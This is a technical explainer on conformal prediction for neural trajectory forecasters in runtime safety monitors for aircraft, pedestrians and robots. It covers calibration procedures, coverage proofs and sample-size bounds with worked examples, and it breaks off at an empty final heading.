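# Conformal prediction for learned trajectory predictors in safety monitoring

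## Trajectory forecasts, safety monitors and prediction regions

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts a margin of error around a predictive model's output. The user chooses a failure probability δ, say 0.05, and the method returns a set of outcomes that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. It requires a record of the model's past errors and assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The user doesn't need to know that distribution or how the model works internally. This makes the method attractive for cars, aircraft and robots, which increasingly depend on neural networks that nobody can fully analyse. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) attribute the fragility of such networks to the difficulty of training them, differences between training and deployment,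 and a lack of robustness.

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) studies a simulated F-16 fighter manoeuvring close to the ground. An onboard computer receives its altitude 100 times a second and must determine whether the aircraft will stay above 750 metres for the next 200 steps, or two seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such requirements. Verification before take-off may show that 99 per cent of all flights are safe, but the present flight may be among the other one per cent. A *runtime monitor* therefore checks the flight in progress. A classical monitor uses the states so far to test whether all possible continuations satisfy the requirement or all violate it. When the aircraft is low, some continuations climb and some descend, so the result is often inconclusive.

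A *predictive monitor* uses a forecast to narrow down the possible continuations. *Predictive Monitoring with Logic-Calibrated Uncertainty for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ma, Stankovic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an insulin pump that reduces its dose when a forecast shows dangerously low blood sugar. In the aircraft example, a *trajectory predictor* uses the altitudes observed so far to predict the next 200, and the *prediction region* is a band around these predictions. The monitor warns if the lower edge of the band falls below 750 metres.

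### The predictor

Write x(0), …, x(t) for the observed states and x̂(t+1), …, x̂(t+H) for the forecasts of the next H states. A trajectory predictor is any function from the first list to the second. Lindemann and colleagues use a recurrent neural network, which processes the observations one at a time. At step s it combines the new observation x(s) with a list of numbers left over from the step before, the hidden state a(s − 1), and computes a new hidden state:

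a(s) = A(x(s), a(s − 1)).

The network applies the same function A, with weights fixed by training, at every step, so it can handle a past of any length. The hidden state is its only memory, so if the rate of descent a second ago matters for the forecast, the hidden state has to retain some information about it. Deeper networks stack several layers, and each layer above the first also receives the hidden state of the layer below. After the last observation, an output function, typically linear, converts the top layer's hidden state into all H forecasts at once. The aircraft network had two layers of width 50 and received only altitudes, although speed and pitch could have improved its forecasts.

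A plain recurrent network rewrites its whole hidden state at every step. Over hundreds of steps the effect of an early observation tends to fade, and so does the training signal that should teach the network to keep it. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which is what the aircraft study used, adds a second store, the cell c(s), with the update

c(s) = f(s) · c(s − 1) + i(s) · g(s),

where the multiplication runs component by component. Here g(s) is candidate new content. The forget gate f(s) and the input gate i(s) are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step from the new observation and the previous hidden state. They set how much old content stays and how much new content enters, and an output gate sets how much of the cell passes into the hidden state. When f is near 1 and i near 0, a value can cross many steps almost unchanged.

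Many current forecasters are built differently. A transformer computes weights over all the observed steps and draws on each of them directly, rather than keeping a running summary. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in stages until a plausible future path remains, and repeated runs give different paths. A world model forecasts how the whole scene will develop, often in a compressed internal form and often as a function of the vehicle's actions.

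Calibration works the same way for any predictor. The procedure runs the predictor on the earlier part of each recorded trajectory and compares the forecast with what happened next. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) states the guarantee for any fitted model, even an extremely poor one, although a poor model produces a large prediction region, possibly an infinite one. An engineer who replaces an LSTM with a transformer repeats the calibration on the recorded flights to get a new threshold.

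The predictor must not have been trained on the recorded flights, which is harder to establish for a large pretrained model than for a small network trained in-house. A model that produces many paths also needs a fixed rule for measuring its error, such as the distance from the true path to the nearest sampled one. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a simple version as an exercise, in which a model makes two predictions of a single number. The prediction region is then the union of two intervals, which suits a future that may go either of two ways.

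### Why the forecast alone is not enough

Suppose the lowest altitude in the forecast is 780 metres, so the aircraft seems to clear the limit by 30 metres. That margin is ample if the network usually errs by 5 metres over two seconds, but it means very little if the network usually errs by 60. The forecast alone does not show how large the network's errors usually are.

Ma and colleagues examined air-quality records from 437 stations in China and found stretches whose average readings agreed for five hours and then spread widely over the next five. An ordinary recurrent network always returns the same forecast for the same past, so its single forecast does not show this spread. Ma and colleagues also counted the ten-hour stretches at one location in which the air-quality index stayed below a limit throughout. There were 2,807 with a limit of 50 and 2,895 with a limit of 51, so for 88 stretches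 an error of one index point could change whether the limit is judged to have been met.

The usual remedy is to make the network estimate its own uncertainty. Ma and colleagues do this with Bayesian recurrent networks, which treat the forecast as a probability distribution. They obtain this distribution through stochastic regularisation. Dropout, the best-known form, switches off randomly chosen units of the network. Designers normally use it only in training, but if it stays on during forecasting, repeated runs on the same past give different futures. At each future step, the monitor fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the predicted values and computes an interval at a chosen confidence level, such as 95 per cent.

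Such an interval may not contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. Its width depends on how much the network's output varies when units drop out, and the designer chooses the dropout rate. Ma and colleagues report that the estimated uncertainty changes with the dropout technique and rate, and that choosing them by the usual criteria tends to overestimate it. They instead tune both by the quality of the resulting monitor verdicts. Their interval also divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of samples, which is the formula for uncertainty about an average. Running the network more times would therefore narrow the interval without making the future any more certain.

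Ensembles have a related weakness. The designer trains several networks from different starting weights and uses the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. But when the networks are trained on the same flights, their predictions can be close together and still wrong, for instance during a manoeuvre that none of those flights contained.

In all these methods, the stated confidence is correct if the assumed model is correct, but the calculation doesn't check whether it is. Conformal prediction adds a check by using errors on recorded flights to set the size of the region. The Bayesian model can still be used. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) recommends using any available prior knowledge to build the predictor and the measure of error. The regions will be small if that knowledge is right and larger than necessary if it is wrong, but the coverage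 will hold in both cases.

### Scores, coverage and exchangeability

A *nonconformity score* R measures how badly a forecast missed. For the aircraft, R is the largest gap in metres between forecast and actual altitude at any of the 200 steps, so each flight has one score. The *calibration set* consists of K recorded trajectories that were not used for training. In this example, K is 9 and the scores, again invented, are 4, 7, 9, 11, 12, 15, 18, 22 and 31 metres.

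If nothing sets a tenth flight apart from the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the ten. Ignoring ties, that score therefore has a one in ten chance of being the highest. With the threshold C at 31 metres, the actual path stays within 31 metres of the forecast with probability 0.9, so δ is 0.1. The prediction region is the band extending 31 metres to either side of the forecast. If the forecast's lowest point is 780 metres, the band reaches down to 749 metres and the monitor warns.

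*Coverage* is the probability that the true future lies in the region. The 0.9 in the example is *marginal* coverage, which is averaged over the random draw of both the nine recorded flights and the tenth. If the nine flights were unusually smooth, C would be too small, and the *calibration-conditional* coverage, meaning the coverage on later flights given those nine, would be below 0.9. *Conditional* coverage is the coverage within one kind of situation, such as steep dives. It can be poor there even when the marginal guarantee holds, provided coverage is better in other situations.

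A Bayesian will object that a pilot cares about the current flight, given everything observed so far, and not about an average over flights. Shafer and Vovk concede much of this. They note that it is safe to offer odds of 19 to 1 on a 95 per cent region before any data arrive, but that one may wish to withdraw the offer after seeing the data. For example, a predictor with only two possible labels can return a region containing both, which is certain to be right, or an empty region, which is certain to be wrong. They argue that it is still useful to know that 95 per cent of one's predictions are correct, even when one cannot attach that probability to each of them. This defence seems reasonable for a monitor that runs on many flights, though incomplete if the failures are concentrated in the dangerous manoeuvres.

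Formally, the condition that "nothing sets this flight apart" is *exchangeability*. Random quantities are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Shafer and Vovk illustrate this with numbered tiles. One person writes the observed values on tiles and shakes them in a bag, and another looks inside without knowing the original order. If the values are 3, 4, 4, 7 and 7, exchangeability means that all 30 distinct orders are equally probable, so the last value was a 4 with probability 2/5.

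Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable quantities can also be dependent. Suppose two coins favour the same side, each landing on it nine times in ten, but nobody knows which side it is. The first toss then gives information about the second, yet heads-tails is as probable as tails-heads. Flights that share an unknown condition, such as a sensor offset common to the whole fleet, are likewise dependent but still exchangeable, as long as the new flight shares the condition too.

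Successive steps of a single trajectory are not exchangeable. Randomly shuffling the steps of a whole flight gives a path that no aircraft can fly. The forecast errors also depend on their position in the sequence. In the F-16 study, the prediction regions grew with the distance into the future, since a forecast 200 steps ahead is generally worse than one 50 steps ahead. The 200 errors of one flight therefore cannot serve as 200 calibration scores.

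The solution is to treat each whole trajectory as one data point. Lindemann and colleagues assume they have K independent draws from an unknown distribution over complete trajectories. Within a trajectory, each state may depend on earlier ones in any way. In the simulator, they obtain independent flights by drawing the initial altitude, speed, orientation and rates of rotation afresh each time. Each flight is reduced to a single score, so the scores are also independent and the ranking argument applies. This approach needs more data, because an hour of continuous recording at 100 steps a second contains 360,000 steps but counts as only one trajectory. Cutting it into overlapping pieces does not make the pieces independent.

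### Origins

Conformal prediction began with *Learning by Transduction*, in which Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998) sought to measure how far one could trust each prediction from a support-vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by a boundary. They gave the new object each label in turn and counted the examples that determined the boundary. A label was implausible if it made the new object one of only a few such examples, because under independent sampling every example was equally likely to be one of them. In a test on handwritten 2s and 7s, predictions chosen to maximise this confidence made five errors in 100, compared with one for the ordinary machine. They therefore kept the ordinary predictions and attached the confidence to them, much as a monitor today leaves its predictor unchanged.

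According to Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005) with Vovk and Gammerman. In 2002, Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman had already published split conformal prediction, the version that suits large networks. It trains the model once on one part of the data and computes the scores on the rest.

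## Calibrating a forecast on held-out trajectories

Split conformal prediction reduces a collection of recorded trajectories to one number, the threshold C. The simplest case has a single forecast time. At time t the predictor forecasts the state h steps later, x̂(t+h), and the monitor needs a region that contains the true state x(t+h) with probability at least 1 − δ. (A region for all H steps together needs a different score.)

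### The procedure

1. Divide the recorded trajectories at random into a training set and a calibration set of K trajectories, keeping each trajectory whole.
2. Train the predictor on the training set and change nothing in it afterwards.
3. Run the predictor on each calibration trajectory up to time t and compute the score R = ‖x(t+h) − x̂(t+h)‖, the distance between the true and the forecast position.
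4. Sort the K scores from smallest to largest.
5. Compute p = ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and let C be the p-th smallest score. If p is larger than K, let C be infinite.
6. In operation, draw a ball of radius C around each new forecast x̂(t+h).

The ball is a disc in the plane and an interval for a single quantity such as altitude. Calculating C takes little computation. According to Lindemann and colleagues, sorting takes on the order of K log K operations, and the engineer does it once, before deployment. C is constant after that, so the monitor needs little computation beyond the forecast itself.

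The division in step 1 leaves less data for training and for calibration, since no trajectory is used for both. Angelopoulos and colleagues justify the split by explaining that a network tends to fit its training data too closely. Its errors there are therefore smaller than on new cases, and a threshold based on them would be too low. Refitting the predictor for every candidate outcome avoids the split but takes far more computation.

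Suppose a car forecasts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, and an engineer has 19 calibration recordings, each of a different pedestrian in a different place. The sorted position errors, invented for this example, are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.1, 2.4, 2.9 and 4.2 metres.

For 90 per cent coverage, p = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, and the radius is the second-largest error, 2.9 metres. For 95 per cent, p = 19 and the radius is the largest error, 4.2 metres. The disc's area more than doubles, by an amount that depends on a single recording. For 99 per cent, p = ⌈19.8⌉ = 20. There is no twentieth score, so C is infinite and the region is the whole plane, however small the 19 errors are.

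*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) defines the same region through p-values ("inductive" is another name for "split"). A candidate position's score is its distance from the forecast, and its p-value is the fraction of the K + 1 scores, including its own, that are at least that large. The region consists of all candidates whose p-value exceeds δ. The method thus tests whether a candidate would be an outlier among the recorded errors. Two calibration errors are larger than 2.5 metres, so a position at that distance from the forecast has a p-value of 3/20, or 0.15, and lies inside the 90 per cent disc. A position 3.5 metres away has a p-value of 2/20, which does not exceed 0.1, so it lies outside.

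### Why the region covers

Let R(0) be the score of the new trajectory, which we can compute only after the two seconds have passed, and let R(1), …, R(K) be the calibration scores. Suppose the K + 1 scores are exchangeable and distinct. Then R(0) is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to K + 1.

The true position lies in the region exactly when R(0) ≤ C. In that case fewer than p calibration scores are smaller than R(0), so its rank is at most p. If instead R(0) > C, at least p calibration scores are smaller, and its rank is at least p + 1. The coverage is therefore the probability of a rank no higher than p:

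P(R(0) ≤ C) = p/(K+1) = ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉/(K+1).

Rounding up never lowers the numerator and adds less than one to it, which gives both bounds:

1 − δ ≤ P(R(0) ≤ C) ≤ 1 − δ + 1/(K+1).

With 19 recordings, the coverage is exactly 90 per cent for δ = 0.1 and exactly 95 per cent for δ = 0.05, because 20 × 0.9 and 20 × 0.95 are whole numbers. With 25 recordings and δ = 0.1, 26 × 0.9 = 23.4 rounds up to p = 24, so the coverage is 24/26, about 92 per cent.

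The lower bound still holds when scores tie, because a new score equal to C counts as covered. The upper bound requires the scores to have a continuous joint distribution, so that ties have probability zero. For example, if a tracker reports positions on a coarse grid and the predictor always picks the right cell, every score is zero, so C is zero and coverage is 100 per cent whatever δ the engineer chose. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* notes that adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores removes the ties. A safety monitor relies on the lower bound, so it does not need this step.

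Lindemann and colleagues write C as the (1−δ) quantile of the list R(1), …, R(K), ∞, where ∞ replaces the unknown R(0). Ideally, the threshold would be the p-th smallest of all K + 1 scores, including R(0). But if R(0) lies above that value, replacing it with ∞ doesn't change the p-th smallest value. R(0) therefore exceeds the threshold from one list exactly when it exceeds the threshold from the other, and the engineer can compute the threshold from the list with ∞ in advance.

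Leaving out the infinite entry noticeably lowers coverage when K is small. With ten recordings and δ = 0.1, an engineer might take the ninth-smallest score, since nine tenths of ten is nine. By the rank argument, coverage is then 9/11, about 82 per cent. Including the infinite entry makes p = ⌈9.9⌉ = 10 and raises coverage to 10/11, about 91 per cent.

The same formula gives the smallest usable calibration set. C is finite only if p ≤ K. Because K is a whole number, this is the same as (K+1)(1−δ) ≤ K, which rearranges to 1 ≤ (K+1)δ and hence to

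K ≥ (1−δ)/δ.

Calibration needs at least 9 recordings for 90 per cent coverage, 19 for 95 per cent, 99 for 99 per cent and 999 for 99.9 per cent. At each minimum, the radius is the largest error in those recordings. Reducing the failure probability tenfold requires about ten times as many recordings, and a failure probability of one in a million would require 999,999. For very rare failures, the number of independent recordings available soon becomes the limit, however accurate the predictor is.

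### What the guarantee assumes

The proof requires only that the scores be exchangeable. They are exchangeable if the calibration trajectories and the new trajectory are exchangeable and the engineer fixed the score function before looking at any of them. This means fixing the network's weights, the preprocessing, the forecast time and the formula for the score in advance.

Choosing among trained networks by their calibration results can violate this condition. Suppose an engineer trains twenty networks, computes C for each on the same calibration set and installs the one with the smallest C. Her choice favours a network that happened to do well on those K recordings. The new trajectory had no part in the choice, so its score is no longer exchangeable with theirs, and the coverage can fall below 1 − δ. Recomputing C for the chosen network on fresh recordings, not used in the choice, restores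 the guarantee.

According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, the simplest sufficient condition on the training set is that it is independent of the calibration and new trajectories. A weaker condition is also enough, namely that the calibration and new trajectories are exchangeable with each other given the training set. This holds, for instance, when all the trajectories, including those in the training set, are jointly exchangeable.

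Neither condition requires the training data to resemble the calibration data or the new trajectories. A network trained in a simulator can have valid prediction regions on real roads if the calibration recordings come from the same roads as the new trajectories. Its forecasts may be poor there, but the larger calibration errors will then make C larger.

The proof also does not depend on the shape of the error distribution, which may be skewed, have two peaks, or include a few very large errors.

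The proof of coverage does not assume that the predictor is accurate. Suppose a predictor always forecasts that the pedestrian will stay where she is. At a walking speed of 1.4 metres a second, her true position after two seconds is 2.8 metres away, so the calibrated disc has to reach roughly as far as pedestrians can walk in that time. The disc still contains her true position with probability 1 − δ, but its size causes false alarms. A monitor using it would warn whenever somebody stood within a few metres of the car's path, and a driver would soon switch it off.

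*A Gentle Introduction* describes the extreme case, in which the scores are random noise. The region then contains a random selection of outcomes, which is large enough to achieve the stated coverage but useless for any decision. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about the quality of a calibrated monitor's predictor from its 95 per cent coverage, and can learn more from the radius of the region.

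### Several scores from one recording

Recordings are expensive, and an engineer with only a few may want more than one score from each. Single time steps are not exchangeable, however, so *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) calibrates on whole trajectories, as the F-16 study does.

Scores from overlapping windows of the same recording are not exchangeable. A one-minute recording of a pedestrian at ten time steps a second yields more than 500 starting points for a two-second forecast. If the pedestrian stops abruptly at second 31, every forecast made in the preceding two seconds misses the stop, so about twenty consecutive windows have large errors from a single event. Neighbouring scores are therefore much more alike than distant ones. Exchangeability would require the first and second scores to have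 the same joint distribution as the first and five-hundredth, which they clearly don't.

Counting windows from the same recording as separate calibration points can reduce coverage. In an extreme case, all windows of a recording have the same error, because of that pedestrian's gait or that camera's mounting, and the errors of different recordings are independent. Five recordings with 100 windows each then give 500 scores but only five different values. For δ = 0.1 the engineer computes p = ⌈501 × 0.9⌉ = 451, which selects the largest of the five values. A sixth recording stays within that value with probability 5/6, so the true coverage is 83 per cent (own calculation) instead of the intended 90. If she had counted five recordings instead of 500 windows, the formula would have returned an infinite radius, because five recordings are too few for this δ. With a single recording the coverage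 would be one half.

Real recordings are less extreme, and calibration on a single series often works better than the theory of exchangeable data would suggest. Barber and Pananjady (2025) set out to explain why in *Predictive inference for time series*. In their simulation, each error is a sum of t + 1 consecutive random terms, so errors up to t steps apart share some terms. Coverage fell below the 90 per cent target whenever t was above zero, and the shortfall appeared to be proportional to t/n, where n is the number of calibration steps.

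They then proved a bound of this kind for any stationary series, meaning one whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. Let L be the number of past steps that the predictor uses, and let m(τ) measure how far two stretches of the series are from being independent when a gap of τ steps separates them. The coverage for the next step is at least

1 − δ − min over τ of [(τ + L)/(n − L + 1) + 2m(τ)].

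A longer gap raises the first term and normally lowers the second. An hour of recording at ten steps a second gives n = 36,000. If the predictor uses the last 20 steps and the dependence is negligible after 30 seconds (τ = 300), the loss of coverage is at most about 0.9 percentage points (own calculation). *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) had already shown that coverage approximately holds for such series, but according to Barber and Pananjady, its bound shrinks only with the square root of τ/n, which is about 0.09 in this example.

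Barber and Pananjady note that a predictor that uses past steps makes the scores dependent even if the data are exchangeable, because consecutive scores share inputs. This is why the loss includes L.

The result is reassuring for a monitor that calibrates on the first hour of a flight and forecasts the next step, but it doesn't help when a monitor calibrates on one flight and runs on another. The theorem assumes that the new point continues the same series, so its bound doesn't account for differences in aircraft, crew or weather between flights. In the five-recording example, each recording is perfectly regular on its own, and all the loss comes from differences between recordings.

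Several agents in one scene cause a similar difficulty. Twelve pedestrians at a crossing see the same lights and react to one another, and if a bus blocks the camera, the forecasts for all of them suffer. Their errors are therefore dependent, and a hundred such scenes do not provide 1,200 independent scores. Two errors from the same scene also have a different joint distribution from two errors from different scenes, so the error for a pedestrian in a new scene is not exchangeable with the twelve, even if the twelve are exchangeable among themselves.

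The remedy is to take one score from each independent recording. The engineer can randomly pick one starting time from each recording and one agent from each scene, without looking at the errors. C then covers a randomly chosen agent at a randomly chosen time in a new scene. If the monitor must cover all agents together, the score can instead be the largest error in the scene. In both cases, K is the number of scenes.

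Whether calibration samples count as independent depends on what will be new in operation. If the cars will drive through intersections that aren't in the data, fifty recordings from one intersection are not fifty independent samples, much as fifty windows from one recording are not. Each recording must also go entirely into either the training set or the calibration set. If its windows are split between the two, the network trains on near-copies of the calibration data, and its errors on that data will be smaller than its errors on new recordings.

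### From the average to one calibration set

The 1 − δ guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. Lindemann and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot that has to reach two places whose positions it knows only from noisy sensors. They aimed for 95 per cent coverage and repeated the procedure 500 times, each time with a fresh calibration set and one new case. The regions covered the truth 96.3 per cent of the time with K = 100, 94.7 per cent with K = 500 and 95.7 per cent with K = 1,000. With 500 repetitions, each figure has a standard deviation of about one percentage point (own calculation), so all three are consistent with the guarantee. As the theory predicts, more calibration data did not raise average coverage.

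A manufacturer, however, calibrates once and installs the same C in every car. A C that is too small affects the whole fleet, and no later averaging corrects it. The relevant measure for the manufacturer is therefore the calibration-conditional coverage.

Nobody can compute this number without knowing the distribution, but its spread over possible calibration sets is the same for every continuous distribution. Let F(r) be the probability that a new score is at most r. Given the calibration set, the coverage is F(C). If the scores are independent and have a continuous distribution, then F(R(1)), …, F(R(K)) are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Since C is the p-th smallest score, F(C) is the p-th smallest of K such numbers. It follows a Beta distribution, a standard family on the interval from 0 to 1:

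F(C) ~ Beta(K + 1 − ⌊(K+1)δ⌋, ⌊(K+1)δ⌋),

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The first parameter is p again, and the mean is p/(K+1), the marginal coverage from the rank argument. The standard deviation is close to √(δ(1−δ)/(K+2)), so four times as many recordings halve it.

For K = 19 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is the largest score, and its coverage follows a Beta(19, 1) distribution. Coverage is below 90 per cent only if all 19 scores are below the 90th percentile of the score distribution, which has probability 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5 per cent (own calculation). About one in seven engineering teams that followed the procedure correctly would therefore install a monitor with true coverage below 90 per cent, although it was designed for 95 per cent.

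For K = 1,000, the true coverage follows a Beta(951, 50) distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so it will almost always lie between 93 and 97 per cent. *A Gentle Introduction* recommends about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes. In its example, with a target of 90 per cent, coverage typically lies between 88 and 92 per cent.

Ties are harmless here because they can only raise the coverage, but dependence is a more serious problem. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, study calibration and test data that follow each other in one dependent series. They prove a central limit theorem, which gives conditions under which fluctuations in the observed coverage approach a bell curve, and show how dependence changes the size of these fluctuations. When the dependence is very strong and fades very slowly, the limit may not be a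 bell curve. An engineer who calibrates on one long recording therefore can't get the spread of the coverage from the Beta law by setting K to the number of time steps.

### A margin for an unlucky calibration set

Even with K = 1,000 the true coverage falls below 95 per cent for nearly half of all calibration sets (own calculation), though usually by less than a point. A designer who wants more protection can choose a second failure probability, β, and require that

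P_K(F(C) ≥ 1 − δ) ≥ 1 − β,

where P_K refers to the draw of the K calibration trajectories. With δ = 0.05 and β = 0.01, at most one calibration set in a hundred may deliver less than 95 per cent coverage. Guarantees with two such probabilities go by the name PAC, for "probably approximately correct". *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) calls calibration-conditional coverage an increasingly popular line of work.

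Vovk proved that split conformal prediction meets this requirement if the designer merely computes the threshold at a stricter level. In the form that Lindemann and colleagues use, the level 1 − δ becomes

1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/(2K)).

Vovk's Proposition 2a starts instead from the failure probability δ′ that the designer uses to compute C. With probability at least 1 − β, the true failure probability is then at most δ′ + √(ln(1/β)/(2K)). Setting this sum equal to δ and solving for δ′ gives the corrected level.

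The proof counts the calibration scores that exceed r, the radius that would give a coverage of exactly 1 − δ. On average, δK scores do. Coverage falls below 1 − δ only if the threshold C is smaller than r, which requires that at most K − p scores exceed r. Since K − p is never more than δ′K, the count must then fall short of its average by at least (δ − δ′)K. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely the average of independent bounded quantities is to stray far from its mean, and here it bounds the probability of such a shortfall by exp(−2K(δ − δ′)²). Setting this bound equal to β gives the square root. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) restates the result in this form before turning to methods that do not split the data.

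The correction is large for small calibration sets. With β = 0.01 and K = 200 it is 0.107, so the level for 95 per cent coverage would be 105.7 per cent. No score has that rank, so the region is infinite. With K = 1,000 the correction is 0.048 and the level is 99.8 per cent. The designer must then use the second-largest of the 1,000 scores to be confident of covering 95 per cent.

Most of this conservatism comes from Hoeffding's inequality rather than the problem itself. The inequality allows for the largest variance a yes-or-no event can have, 0.25, while an event of probability 0.05 has a variance of only 0.0475. Vovk calls the formula "somewhat crude" and gives a sharper version, Proposition 2b, which uses the exact distribution instead. The number of calibration scores above r is binomial with K trials and probability δ, so the designer can choose the smallest p for which the probability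 of K − p or fewer such scores is at most β. For continuous scores, no smaller p gives the same guarantee.

With K = 200, the probability that at most three scores exceed r is 0.9 per cent, and the probability that at most four do is 2.6 per cent. Only the first is below β = 0.01, so the designer uses the fourth-largest score, the 197th in ascending order, as the threshold. The table gives the rank of the threshold score for δ = 0.05 and β = 0.01 (own calculation).

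| Calibration trajectories | Marginal guarantee only | Square-root correction | Exact binomial version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 87th | none | 90th |
| 200 | 191st | none | 197th |
| 1,000 | 951st | 999th | 966th |

For 95 per cent coverage, the square-root correction needs at least K = 961 recordings to give a finite threshold. The binomial version needs only 90, because 0.95⁹⁰ is just under 0.01. For 99 per cent coverage, the square-root correction needs more than 23,000 recordings, while the binomial version needs 459. Lindemann and colleagues also quote an intermediate formula that suits small δ. At K = 1,000, it sets the threshold at the 982nd score.

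The binomial calculation takes a few lines of code and needs no assumptions beyond those of Vovk's simpler formula, so there is little reason to use the square root except for a quick estimate. When a monitor is calibrated once and then installed across a whole fleet, moving from the 951st score to the 966th seems a small concession. How many metres this adds to the radius depends on how quickly the largest errors grow.

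## Calibrating without holding data back

Splitting the recordings into training and calibration sets does little harm when there are thousands of them. But an engineer with only 40 recordings of aborted landings has to choose between a poorly trained predictor and a threshold based on only a few errors. Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, avoids this choice by using every recording for both training and calibration, so K is now the total number of recorded trajectories.

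### One refit for every candidate

Suppose the monitor has observed a new trajectory up to time t. The full method tests possible futures one at a time:

1. Choose a candidate future y, and add the new trajectory, completed with y, to the K recorded ones.
2. Fit the predictor to all K + 1 trajectories.
3. Compute the score of every trajectory under this predictor, calling the completed one's score R(0).
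4. Keep y if R(0) is no larger than the p-th smallest of the other K scores, where p = ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉ as before.
5. Repeat with the next candidate. The prediction region consists of all the candidates kept.

*Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) defines the region this way for outcomes that are single numbers. In a simple example, the data are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the predictor is their mean, and δ = 0.2. Then p = ⌈5 × 0.8⌉ = 4, so the method rejects a candidate only if it is farther from the mean than all four data points are.

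Adding the candidate 6 raises the mean from 2.5 to 3.2. The data points 1, 2, 3 and 4 are then 2.2, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.8 away from the mean. The candidate is 2.8 away, farther than any of them, so the method rejects it. With the candidate 5, the mean is 3, and the candidate and the data point 1 are both 2 away, so the method keeps 5. For any candidate y, the mean is 2 + y/5 and the candidate's distance from it is |0.8y − 2|. For high candidates, the most distant data point is 1, at 1 + 0.2y, and the candidate is no farther away than this as long as y is at most 5. For low candidates, the most distant data point is 4, at 2 − 0.2y, and the candidate is no farther away than this as long as y is at least 0. The region is therefore [0, 5].

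Splitting the same four data points into two for computing the mean and two for calibration gives p = ⌈3 × 0.8⌉ = 3. There are only two calibration scores, so the interval is infinite. By the minimum derived earlier, split calibration needs four calibration points for this δ, which would leave none for computing the mean. The full method has the same minimum, but every data point counts towards it.

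Coverage holds even though the predictor is trained on all the data. Its errors are smaller than on fresh data, but this applies to the new trajectory as much as to the others. When the candidate equals the true future, the K + 1 trajectories are exchangeable. Training treats them alike, so their scores are exchangeable too, and the rank argument gives coverage of at least 1 − δ. The other candidates affect the size of the region, but not whether it contains the true future.

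### Symmetric fitting and random training

The argument fails if the fitting procedure treats the new trajectory differently from the rest. Suppose the engineer skips the refit and measures every distance from 2.5, the mean of the four recorded numbers. The largest recorded distance is 1.5, which gives the interval [1, 4]. This is too narrow, because the mean was computed from the recorded numbers without the new one, so it tends to be closer to them. If a network memorises its training data, it makes no errors on that data and the interval shrinks to a single point. Barber and colleagues prove that skipping the refit can result in zero coverage.

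The fitting procedure must therefore return the same predictor whatever the order of the data. Means and least-squares fits do this, but many training practices don't, such as giving recent flights more weight, briefly adjusting a network already trained on the K recordings to the candidate, or always using the same twenty recordings to decide when to stop training.

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, starts from random weights and updates them on randomly drawn batches. Reordering the data under the same random seed generally gives a different network, so the condition cannot hold exactly. When one network scores all K + 1 trajectories, a weaker condition is enough: reordering the data must not change the probability distribution of the trained network. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* (2024) formalizes this by requiring that, for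 every reordering of the data, a matching change in the random draws gives the same predictor. Uniformly random batches meet this requirement because renumbering the trajectories only renumbers the draws.

One variant of the full method scores each trajectory with a network trained on the other K, which takes K + 1 trainings per candidate. Sornwanee (2026), in *Full Conformal Prediction under Stochastic Non-Conformity Measure*, shows that the weaker condition is not sufficient for this variant, although several papers had stated that it was. In the simplest counterexample, there are two recorded points and one new one, and their scores are pure noise. The recorded points share one random draw, and the new point has its own. All three scores have the same distribution, but the new one is the largest half the time instead of a third of the time. For δ = 1/3, the coverage is therefore 1/2 instead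 of 2/3 (own calculation).

Drawing independent seeds for each training run restores the guarantee, as does fixing the initial weights and redrawing only the batch order. Engineers often reuse one seed for everything so that others can reproduce their results, but Sornwanee warns that this can break the guarantee.

### The cost for a recurrent network

An LSTM that forecasts a pedestrian's two-dimensional position at 12 time steps outputs 24 numbers, so each candidate future is a point in 24-dimensional space. A grid with ten values per coordinate has 10²⁴ points, and each point requires its own training run. Even a grid with two values per coordinate has almost 17 million points. At one minute per run, a single forecast would take about 32 years (own calculation), and the monitor needs another forecast at the next time step.

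A grid can also reduce coverage if a valid outcome lies between two grid points (Tailor, Correia and colleagues, 2025, *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence*). Image classifiers avoid this problem because their candidates form a finite list of labels. According to *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026), some recent work saves computation by shortening that list. A monitor could do the same if it only had to forecast a manoeuvre, such as a left turn or a stop, but positions are continuous.

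### An exact shortcut for the output layer

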